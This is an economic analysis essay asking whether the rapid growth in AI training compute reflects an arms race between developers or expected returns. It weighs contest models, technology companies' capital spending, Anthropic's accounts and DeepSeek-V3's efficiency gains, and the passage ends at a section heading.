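Borrowing can make the gamble more attractive to the owners. Suppose the owners of the same company put up $5 billion and borrow $15 billion. If demand is weak, the company can repay only $5 billion, so the owners lose their $5 billion and the lenders lose $10 billion. Before interest, the owners' expected profit rises from $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion. Lenders who understood the risk would charge enough interest to cancel this gain. Debt therefore encourages too much investment mainly when lenders underestimate the risk, or when debt pays for projects the company could not otherwise afford.

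Another source of money is circular financing. A chip maker or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer or a smaller cloud provider, and the recipient commits in return to buying chips or computing power for several years. Goswami describes the same money moving between a few firms and reappearing as demand. The developer can then buy more compute before its customers have paid for it, and the supplier can report strong future sales. BIS says these and similar arrangements account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue, though companies disclose few of the terms.

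Circular deals also spread losses. If a developer fails, its supplier loses both a customer and the value of its shares in the developer. AI hardware is specialised, so if a company has to sell it quickly, the most likely buyers may be other AI companies in the same trouble. In the working paper's network analysis, one company's failure can spread to others, especially when a few companies have most of the connections.

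Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model using company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. In the calibrated model, investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level. *The AI investment race* calls this a conservative baseline, and the ratio rises to around three when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall.

A simple calculation suggests that competition raises spending more when customers respond less to extra compute. Suppose the industry's revenue, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of its total spending, and each firm's share of revenue equals its share of spending. A single company would maximize its profit by spending $100 billion to earn $200 billion. Two competing companies would spend $225 billion between them to earn $300 billion, partly to take revenue from each other, and their combined profit would be $75 billion instead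 of $100 billion. Competition therefore makes total spending 2.25 times as large. If customers respond less, so that revenue grows with the 0.3 power of spending instead of the 0.5 power, competition makes total spending about 3 times as large, because extra compute does less to enlarge the market and more to move customers between companies.

The same example shows that competition can raise an industry's total spending much more than it raises the largest budget. The monopolist spends $100 billion, and the two competitors spend $112.5 billion each. Total spending more than doubles, but each competitor's budget is only 12.5% larger than the monopolist's. With the less responsive customers, each competitor's budget is about 50% larger.

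The BIS estimate only partly supports the view that developers are in an arms race. The model assumes a contest in which a few winners take most of the market, so it shows how much over-investment such a contest could cause but does not show that companies are in one. BIS says only that the investment race "may be partly driven" by the belief that few companies will dominate. The estimate also covers AI investment in general, including data centres that serve users, not just training.

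Even a large excess in training budgets would explain little of the growth. At a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, budgets that were 50% too high would be only about four months ahead of where they should be, and budgets three times as high as they should be would be about ten and a half months ahead. Competition could account for much more of the growth if it had become steadily more intense, but a single estimate of the excess is not enough to tell whether it has.

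BIS also used the contest model to calculate the sector's surplus, defined as revenue minus capital expenditure (capex) and debt payments, for total AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, so companies can lose much of the gain from AI even if the technology works. The surplus can become negative in the bad scenario, in which AI's productivity is half what companies expected and some of the financing fails.

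### A race to release new models

A second study, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about whether companies invest too much. It uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing a single line of text. Among model versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release, the typical one lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

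Such rapid losses put pressure on a company to keep improving. Zhang and colleagues used estimates of customer behaviour to calculate that a leading developer would lose share at a rate equivalent to about 87% a year if it stopped releasing new models. If all the leading developers of closed models stopped together, each would still lose share to freely available open-weight models, at a rate of about 41% a year. An agreement among the leaders to stop would therefore remove much of the pressure, but not all.

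These figures come from customers who find it unusually easy to switch. Half of the marketplace's classified traffic is for programming, where models lose share quickly, but in translation the leading versions lost none. Large companies that buy through negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably switch more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues then built a game in which two equal developers decide each month whether to release a new model. The best available technology improves at a fixed rate. A release costs a fixed amount and brings the developer's model up to that level, while a developer that waits saves the money but falls further behind.

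By one set of estimates, a developer with 27% of the market and a model equal to its rivals' would rise to 46% if its model moved just 0.3 standard deviations ahead, and fall to 14% if it moved the same distance behind. Because the gain from getting ahead is larger than the loss from falling behind, a developer prefers to leap ahead or drop back rather than always match its rival. As a result, two competing developers take turns leading.

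| Cost of a release, as a share of the two developers' annual revenue | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8% | Each developer releases one to two months after its rival, and the lead changes 8 to 12 times a year |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern, because each developer keeps wanting to change its plan in response to the other |
| 4–6% | Each releases five to six months after its rival, and the lead changes two or three times a year |

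The developers are in a race but not a prisoner's dilemma. They never release in the same month, because each developer's best release time depends on what the other has just done.

Wherever the game has a stable pattern, competing developers release more often than a cartel maximising their joint profit would, because they take business from each other. Competition therefore makes them spend more than they would by agreement. But a planner who also counted the benefits to customers would release even more often than the competitors.

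The planner's preference comes from two opposing effects. Part of a developer's gain from improving its model is profit taken from rivals, which does not benefit society, and this encourages too much investment. Customers also get some benefit that they don't pay for, and because the developer ignores it, this encourages too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first effect is 74% as large as the second, or between 15% and 89% under other assumptions about prices and profit margins. In the 74% case, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer. This calculation assumes that rivals don't change their strategies, but the release game, in which they do respond, gives the same ordering.

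In the square-root example, competition can increase spending and still leave it too low. A single company or a cartel would spend $100 billion, while two competitors would together spend $225 billion. If customers also received benefits beyond what they pay, equal in value to the industry's revenue, a planner would want the industry to spend $400 billion. BIS charts a surplus that leaves out these extra benefits, so its chart cannot show whether they would justify the investment.

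The arms-race interpretation concerns how much more developers spend because they have rivals, not how much they ought to spend. In both models, rivalry increases spending. However, the release game has little direct bearing on training compute, because its frontier advances at the same speed whatever developers do, and they choose only how often to catch up with it. A developer can also release several versions based on one pre-trained model, so more frequent releases may require more post-training and testing without a larger pre-training run.

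### How competition can reduce investment

Competition also lowers prices, which leaves less profit to pay for training. Suppose a model costs $20 billion to train, and a company without competitors would earn $60 billion from it after running costs. If two companies train equally good models and customers buy the cheaper one, each company will undercut the other until the price covers only running costs, and both will lose the $20 billion they spent on training. A second company that expected this would not train the model, or would train a cheaper one for other customers.

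Competition need not always push compute up. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) shows why, though it is mainly about where the energy for AI comes from. In its model, a developer chooses how capable to make its AI, and greater capability takes more computing and more energy. In an extension with two developers, competition reduces profit margins, so energy costs matter more to both. When the potential market is moderate, this encourages them to use renewable power and weakens the case for frontier models that depend on fossil fuels. When the market is strong enough, margins stay large enough for both developers to build frontier models anyway.

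Zhang and colleagues find a similar effect in the marketplace data. If prices stay the same, a rival's better model reduces the value of a small improvement to an existing model whenever the existing model has less than 68% of the market. The largest share in their data was 47%, so this held for every model. A developer may therefore respond to a rival's success by giving up on small improvements, but it may still find a large one worthwhile, since overtaking the rival would win it many more customers.

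Whether competition raises or lowers spending depends partly on how different the models are. If customers see them as interchangeable, price competition can eliminate the return on a training run. If customers pay considerably more for the best model, or many of them switch to it, developers have a strong reason to outspend one another. Market size matters too, because a developer can accept thin margins if it can spread the fixed cost of training over enough customers.

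Developers also spend more when extra spending improves their models more. The basic contest assumes that doubling a firm's spending doubles its weight in the competition. If its weight instead grows with spending to the power r, each of n firms competing for a prize worth V spends r(n − 1)V/n². Two firms competing for $100 billion would each spend $12.5 billion if r were 0.5 and $50 billion if r were 2, when together they would spend the full value of the prize.

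The value of r for training compute depends on how strongly customers respond to capability and how much additional compute improves it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable, at the same price, attracts about 15 times as much use relative to its alternatives. But scaling laws imply that each further improvement in prediction takes a much larger increase in compute. If that makes training compute an expensive way to improve capability, a developer can compete fiercely and still put its next dollar into better algorithms, post-training or lower prices.

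## Do developers buy compute because their rivals do, or because it pays?

Fear of rivals and hope of profit often lead to the same purchases. When AI sells well, for example, either motive will lead a company to order more chips. The table lists what we would expect to see under the race reading and under the returns reading.

| | If rivals drive the spending | If expected returns drive it |
|---|---|---|
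| Capital expenditure (capex) | Rises at several companies together | Also rises together, if the companies see the same demand |
| Cash flow | Negative, and the extra compute may never earn back its cost | Negative during fast growth, but the extra compute later earns back its cost |
| Scarce chips | Developers outbid one another to secure them | Developers pay more because their customers do |
| Chips a developer can spare | It keeps them from its rivals | It rents them to whoever pays most |
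| Growth before the chatbot market | Slower, unless laboratories were competing for something else | Slower, unless laboratories expected to profit much later |

### Four companies double their spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the capex of the largest technology companies from their filings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what the companies expected, as of October, to spend in 2026, which totals $720–740 billion for four of them. The table combines the two sources, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

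| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 140 |
| Total | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 730 |

(Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, and the last is for the calendar year, so its final jump is exaggerated.)

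The combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell slightly in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Then each company raised its capex by at least 39% in 2024 and at least 48% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's capex rose 118%, Google's 114% and Meta's 80%, which implies only about 30% for Microsoft. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds Oracle and SpaceX and finds that the six companies were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion, seven times their rate when ChatGPT came out.

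Klein also notes that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling computing capacity to others, while the rest also invest in compute for their own AI laboratories. If a race between laboratories drove the spending, one might expect the companies that own laboratories to increase it faster. In the forecasts in Wachter and Wachter, capex grows 3.6-fold from 2024 to 2026 at Google, Microsoft and Meta combined, and 2.9-fold at Amazon and Oracle combined. This difference suggests a race, but it is weak evidence because it is small, Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and Oracle's capex on its own grows ninefold. Amazon and Oracle may also be building capacity for other companies' laboratories that are in the race. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on the capacity it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic.

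### What executives say about the risk

In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. People often quote these remarks as admissions of an arms race.

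Pichai's argument would hold even if Google had no rivals. He reasoned that Google could find other uses for infrastructure it had built too early. If a surplus data centre loses little money and having too few means turning customers away, a company should lean towards building too many. Zuckerberg's argument is closer to the arms-race explanation, because being late matters most if a rival gets there first.

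In late 2026, executives at the big technology companies mostly talked about returns. Amazon's management called the build-out "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said its cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's management acknowledged its Muse models were expensive to run, but expected to make them over ten times more cost-efficient within a year and profitable once revenue grew.

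Anthropic's statements sound more like a race. Its stock-market prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), says that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It also reports that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and thinks most such measures must apply to the whole industry. This position is good evidence of rivalry because it makes Anthropic's choice depend on what others choose, but it concerns the pace of development in general rather than a particular compute budget.

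All these people had reasons for their choice of words. Executives on an earnings call speak to shareholders who want profits, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk, including competition.

### Spending more than comes in

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for its capex. For Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. (Google's minus $9.1 billion for the quarter is a less clear case, because it also had a European Commission fine to pay and was stocking up on chip systems to sell.)

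Any business that grows this fast can have negative cash flow, so negative cash flow doesn't by itself show that developers are competing recklessly. Suppose a server costs $100,000 and earns $40,000 a year, after running costs, for six years, for a total of 2.4 times its price. A company buys 100 servers in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. In the third year it spends $40 million on new servers and collects $12 million from the 300 it already had. It spends $28 million more than it collects that year, even though every server is a good investment.

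The result depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. If they become useless after two years, each one earns $80,000 and loses money. Google assumes its servers generally stay useful for six years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because new chips make old ones uneconomic and heavy use wears them out. On that assumption, AI companies' revenue in 2030 would fall over $1.5 trillion short of what they need. The consultancy Bain estimates a shortfall of $800 billion.

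The paper suggests that companies could be spending anyway so they can offer cheap, plentiful AI now and win business customers who will later find it hard to switch. In that case, companies would be buying compute because they expect it to pay, but they would have to hurry because a rival could sign up the customers first.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the paper's case. The paper assumed that the abilities of AI models were levelling off, but they have not levelled off. Developers are also paying more to rent chips, which they would hardly do if chips were nearly worthless after two years.

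### Sold-out capacity

The best evidence that developers buy compute because it pays is the shortage of computing capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Chittum reports that revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Rental prices for chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of the year. If companies were building only to keep up with one another, some of their data centres would probably stand empty.

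Demand for cloud computing could also come from the race itself. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices. If the two were bidding for chips out of fear of each other, cloud companies would still have customers willing to pay, and expanding would be profitable. A race between developers can therefore produce profits for their suppliers. To see whether compute pays in the end, one has to look at what the developers' own customers spend.

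### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus makes this possible for one leading developer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) give figures from the updated version.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
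| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Customers are clearly paying for what the compute produces, and the operating loss makes the business look weaker than it was. That loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.

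The order of events early in the year also fits the view that developers buy compute because it pays. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter, and that the company was then expected to double its compute spending in the second. Anthropic had been rationing access to its models, so it had customers waiting before it bought the extra capacity.

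The third quarter is less encouraging. Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, or about $1.26 for each extra dollar of compute, which also has to cover staff and other costs. The ratio is low partly because $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The ratio may understate the return, since some of the compute went into training models that will earn money later. But it may keep falling if competition gets tougher. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, and Nolan thinks they may reflect rivals' lower prices.

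Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments run for up to 20 years, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that about $214 billion of them depend on conditions or let a party withdraw. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly as much as Anthropic would take in if its revenue stopped growing. A company would sign such contracts only if it expected much higher sales or strongly feared being left without chips.

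Anthropic may have bought compute for both reasons. Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". But they have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Because they profit when it grows, they are hard to describe simply as rivals trying to outspend it.

### xAI rents a data centre to Anthropic

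In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by its competitor xAI, which had become part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, almost half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic was to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. By October, according to Forlini, further deals had given Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029.

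Those chips helped Anthropic, a rival of xAI, serve more customers, and Anthropic raised the usage limits on its products the day it announced the deal. In a pure race, where each developer cares only about staying ahead of the others, xAI would have kept the chips, even if they sat idle. In a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk explained that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. The older chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting and paid for them, as one would expect if developers buy compute because it pays.

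But xAI was still competing. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that SpaceX's AI business spent more than twice its revenue on capex in the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the revenue partly to computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.0 billion that quarter. If all of that payment counted as AI revenue, a rival supplied about two-thirds of the AI business's total and so helped pay for SpaceX's next data centres.

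SpaceX can also get the chips back. Cape Fear Advisors reports that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The rental is therefore compatible with a looser kind of race, in which a developer rents out chips it doesn't currently need to finance a bigger effort later. If Musk's account is right, the rental also didn't require xAI to shrink its training runs.

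### How much would AI have to earn?

Wachter and Wachter use the capex figures to work out how productive AI would have to be for the investment to make sense. Their calculation covers the four companies in the capex table and Oracle:

1. Before the boom, in 2022, the companies invested $155 billion a year. If this just replaced equipment that wore out at 25% a year, they owned $620 billion of it.
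2. In the model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to productivity. If AI's productivity rises by a factor of m, they want m × $620 billion.
3. From 2024 to 2027 they have to buy the additional equipment and keep replacing what wears out, which costs $620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75).
4. Actual and expected capex for those four years is $2,452 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7.

The investment therefore breaks even if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. In terms of income, the companies would own about $1.7 trillion of equipment, which under the paper's assumptions has to earn 40% of its value a year, with 25% to replace worn-out equipment and 15% as a return for investors. They would need about $670 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion before the boom. Companies that expect profits beyond the normal return must believe in an even larger productivity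 gain.

The calculation can't distinguish between the two readings, because it assumes that companies invest for profit and is used to infer what their managers must believe if so. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may be wrong, and that a winner-take-all race may lead each company to invest as though it will win a share of the market that they can't all win. They repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Even for a company that expects to win, the investment is therefore hard to justify without a large rise in productivity. But this version still treats all spending as a response to productivity, and leaves out any that merely matches a rival's.

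That assumption can be relaxed by using the BIS working paper's baseline, in which competition raises investment to 1.5 times the efficient level. Productivity would then have to justify only about $1,635 billion of the $2,452 billion, and m would fall to about 1.9. Companies would still have to expect AI to become almost twice as productive. Rivalry could therefore explain a third of the spending, but most of it would still depend on expected returns.

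Almost half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had given formal guidance, and lower spending that year would reduce the factor. The 2022 baseline also includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, and a smaller baseline would raise the factor.

### Rivalry between governments

Governments often describe AI as a race between countries. The US government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and saw China as its main competitor. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, argue that both states and companies are expanding their computing capacity to secure dominance, sometimes without a clear near-term use for it. Their examples include an $8 billion Chinese national AI fund, a $52 billion three-year plan by the Chinese company Alibaba, and €20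 billion from the European Union for large AI data centres.

In a strict arms race, American developers would spend more because China does. The amounts make it doubtful that Chinese spending is a main cause. Private investment in AI in the United States was $109 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's, as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues themselves report. Alibaba plans to spend over three years about a quarter of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. A country may want to stay far ahead, but it doesn't need to raise its spending several-fold to match a rival that spends a twelfth as much.

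Smaller countries may well be responding to the United States, or trying to depend on it less. In the United States, rivalry with China probably matters more through government policy, for example when officials approve power plants faster or restrict chip exports. Such policies can make compute cheaper or easier for American companies to get, but the companies still decide how much to buy.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also consider it reasonable to assume that training compute will keep doubling every 3.4 months. That rate comes from a chart OpenAI published in 2018, and growth at the frontier had already slowed by about then.

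### Compute grew before there was a chatbot market

Training compute did not visibly grow faster after ChatGPT's release, as it should have if competition for chatbot customers had caused the growth. It grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to mid-2025, and faster than that in the years before 2018. Capex growth did speed up, about a year after the release. Competition for chatbot customers therefore can't be the whole cause of the growth in training compute.

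Defenders of the arms-race view can reply, with some justification, that laboratories were already competing for prestige and staff. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Record-breaking results brought laboratories attention, and researchers wanted to work where they could use a lot of compute. DeepMind's Go programs were among the most expensive projects of the time and earned almost nothing directly, but they made the company famous.

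That shows that the laboratories were rivals, but not that one increased its compute because another had. The reply also makes the arms-race interpretation harder to test. Ambitious researchers always want to outdo one another, so if that counts as a race, there is no period without one for comparison.

The returns reading has a similar problem with the early years. Google's translation system, the largest known training run of 2016, improved a real product, but few of the other record models had paying customers. The returns reading can explain those models only by their developers' hopes of distant profits, which are about as hard to check as a desire for prestige.

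Early growth may not have needed much of a motive, because training runs were cheap and researchers had been using far less compute than they could have. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a $1 million run becomes a $150 million run after four years and a run of over $22 billion after eight. A research department can pay for the first of these out of its ordinary budget, but a company would pay for the last only if it expected either large revenues or a serious threat. The growth rate could therefore stay about the same while the reason for it changed. If so, early growth is evidence against a single cause for the whole period, but it is weak evidence of why companies are spending so much now.

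### What evidence could separate the two

We can't tell whether one company's spending causes another's just because both rise at once. In the earlier example of an arms race, two companies each add 50 cents for every dollar the other spends, and their budgets rise from $20 billion to $22 billion when demand grows. The published budgets would be the same if the companies ignored each other and demand alone justified both amounts. Economists call this the reflection problem. Charles Manski gave it that name in 1993 because it resembles trying to tell whether a mirror image causes a person's movements or reflects them.

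The order in which companies raise their compute budgets doesn't show whether they are reacting to each other. One company may spend more because it noticed demand early, and its rival may follow when it notices the same demand. Companies also order capacity years ahead, so the payment date is little evidence of when they decided to buy.

An event that changes one company's spending but not the demand for AI would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a delay in building power lines forces the first company in the example to spend $2 billion less. If the companies are in an arms race, the second cuts its budget by $1 billion. If they ignore each other, the second keeps its budget the same, or spends more to serve the customers that the first has to turn away.

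A small event of this kind occurred in October 2026, when Microsoft lowered its expected capital spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon and Google left their forecasts unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. This looks more like independent decision-making than a race, but the companies reported within days of one another, so they had little time to react, and $5 billion is less than 1% of their combined spending. A useful test would need a much larger interruption or many small ones.

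Such a test would also need separate figures for training, because capex and cloud contracts cover both the chips that serve customers and those that train models, and the motives for the two could differ. A developer might rent more chips because its customers are waiting, and enlarge its next training run because it has heard that a rival plans a bigger one. Internal budget papers could settle this more directly than any public data, if they recorded how much a developer meant to spend on a training run before and after it learned of a rival's plans.

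## Do efficient architectures show that the growth in compute is unnecessary?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering, and many commentators predicted that AI companies would soon need far fewer chips.

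People who think the growth is unnecessary argue that if one developer can match its rivals with a tenth of the compute, the rivals did not need the other nine-tenths. The rivals chose to use it, perhaps because buying chips was easier than finding better methods, or because everyone else was buying them. On this view, growth in compute could stop without holding AI back.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

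DeepSeek combined three main techniques, and each saves something different.

The first is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 divides much of its network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses every parameter. A router scores how well each expert suits the token and selects the few with the highest scores, which run along with some shared experts that process every token. According to DeepSeek (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

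A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relies on a bonus added to each expert's score. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly for experts that received too many tokens and rises slightly for those that received too few. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their output gets.

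Only the active parameters count towards training compute. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, its training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on a similar amount of text, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 11 to 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 actually used.

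The second technique is compressed attention. To produce a new token, a language model uses the earlier ones, and it normally stores long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each of them. DeepSeek-V3 stores a much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run, but it does little to reduce training compute.

The third is 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the training instead of the usual 16-bit arithmetic. This speeds up the chips without changing the FLOP count. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

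Of the three, only the mixture of experts directly lowers the FLOP count. Even that saving is smaller than the ratio of 671 to 37, because a dense model could perform as well with fewer than 671 billion parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate from earlier research that a mixture of experts needs about half as much compute as a dense model of equal performance. If that is right, most of the difference from Llama had other causes, probably including better data and training methods.

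### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.3 million of this, and post-training for $10,000.

The figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also doesn't reflect the cost of buying the hardware, which would have been about $61 million for the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, at $30,000 each. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost of training that model probably isn't included either.

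The fairer comparison for the $5.6 million is with the cost of a single run, such as the $40 million estimated for GPT-4. Commentators often compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

### Which rivals did it match?

DeepSeek found its V3 model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, on a range of benchmarks, though it did worse on factual questions in English. On a broader index, however, V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, which had come out 9.8 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*

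Matching an older model takes less compute than matching a current one, for two reasons. The compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so the older model probably used less than the current leaders. And the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. These two effects multiply, so a developer 9.8 months behind the leaders would need only an eighth or a ninth of their compute, even if its methods were no better than everyone else's.

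DeepSeek-V3 used about a fifteenth as much compute as Gemini Ultra, the largest known training run at the time. By this rough calculation, it was about twice as efficient as the trend would predict, which is a real achievement but much less than a tenfold gain. Epoch AI also regards the model as one more example of a long-running trend.

The comparison with Llama is more dramatic because Llama 3.1 405B was only five months older. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years. But Meta had chosen a dense design even though mixture-of-experts models had existed for years, so Llama was not the most efficient model that anyone could have built in 2024.

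### A decade of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers were tracking algorithmic efficiency, measured by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, well before DeepSeek. The 16-month doubling for image recognition that Lu cites comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and amounts to a 44-fold gain in seven years. They thought this might be a large underestimate because it leaves out the progress that first made such image recognition possible.

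In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, or a doubling about every eight months. They assumed in their main model that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. They tested whether the savings depended on scale and judged the effect negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues disagree. They changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model represents the position of a word, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes each saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better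 tokenizers raised the total to about 76 times, but the estimate by Ho and colleagues is nearly 300 times larger than that.

Scale accounts for most of the difference. Gundlach's team trained transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced after 2017, at a range of sizes. The advantage of transformers grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder to reach. Extended to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same lines give these gains over an LSTM:

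| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else the team included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

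These results weaken the argument that efficiency can replace compute. If they are right, a company that had kept its training runs small would have missed most of the past decade's efficiency gains, even if it had used the same discoveries.

The figures for 2023, however, are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number active in DeepSeek-V3. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that scaling up may have led developers to algorithms that work best at large scale, rather than the other way around. If they had kept compute flat, they might have found different algorithms that suited small budgets.

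Better data may matter more than either side of this dispute assumed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) report small-scale experiments covering 2019 to 2025 in which newer training data improved models more than newer model designs did. They call it naive to conclude that the design work was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten under different assumptions. The threefold annual rate is therefore only a rough guide.

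### Falling prices and short lags

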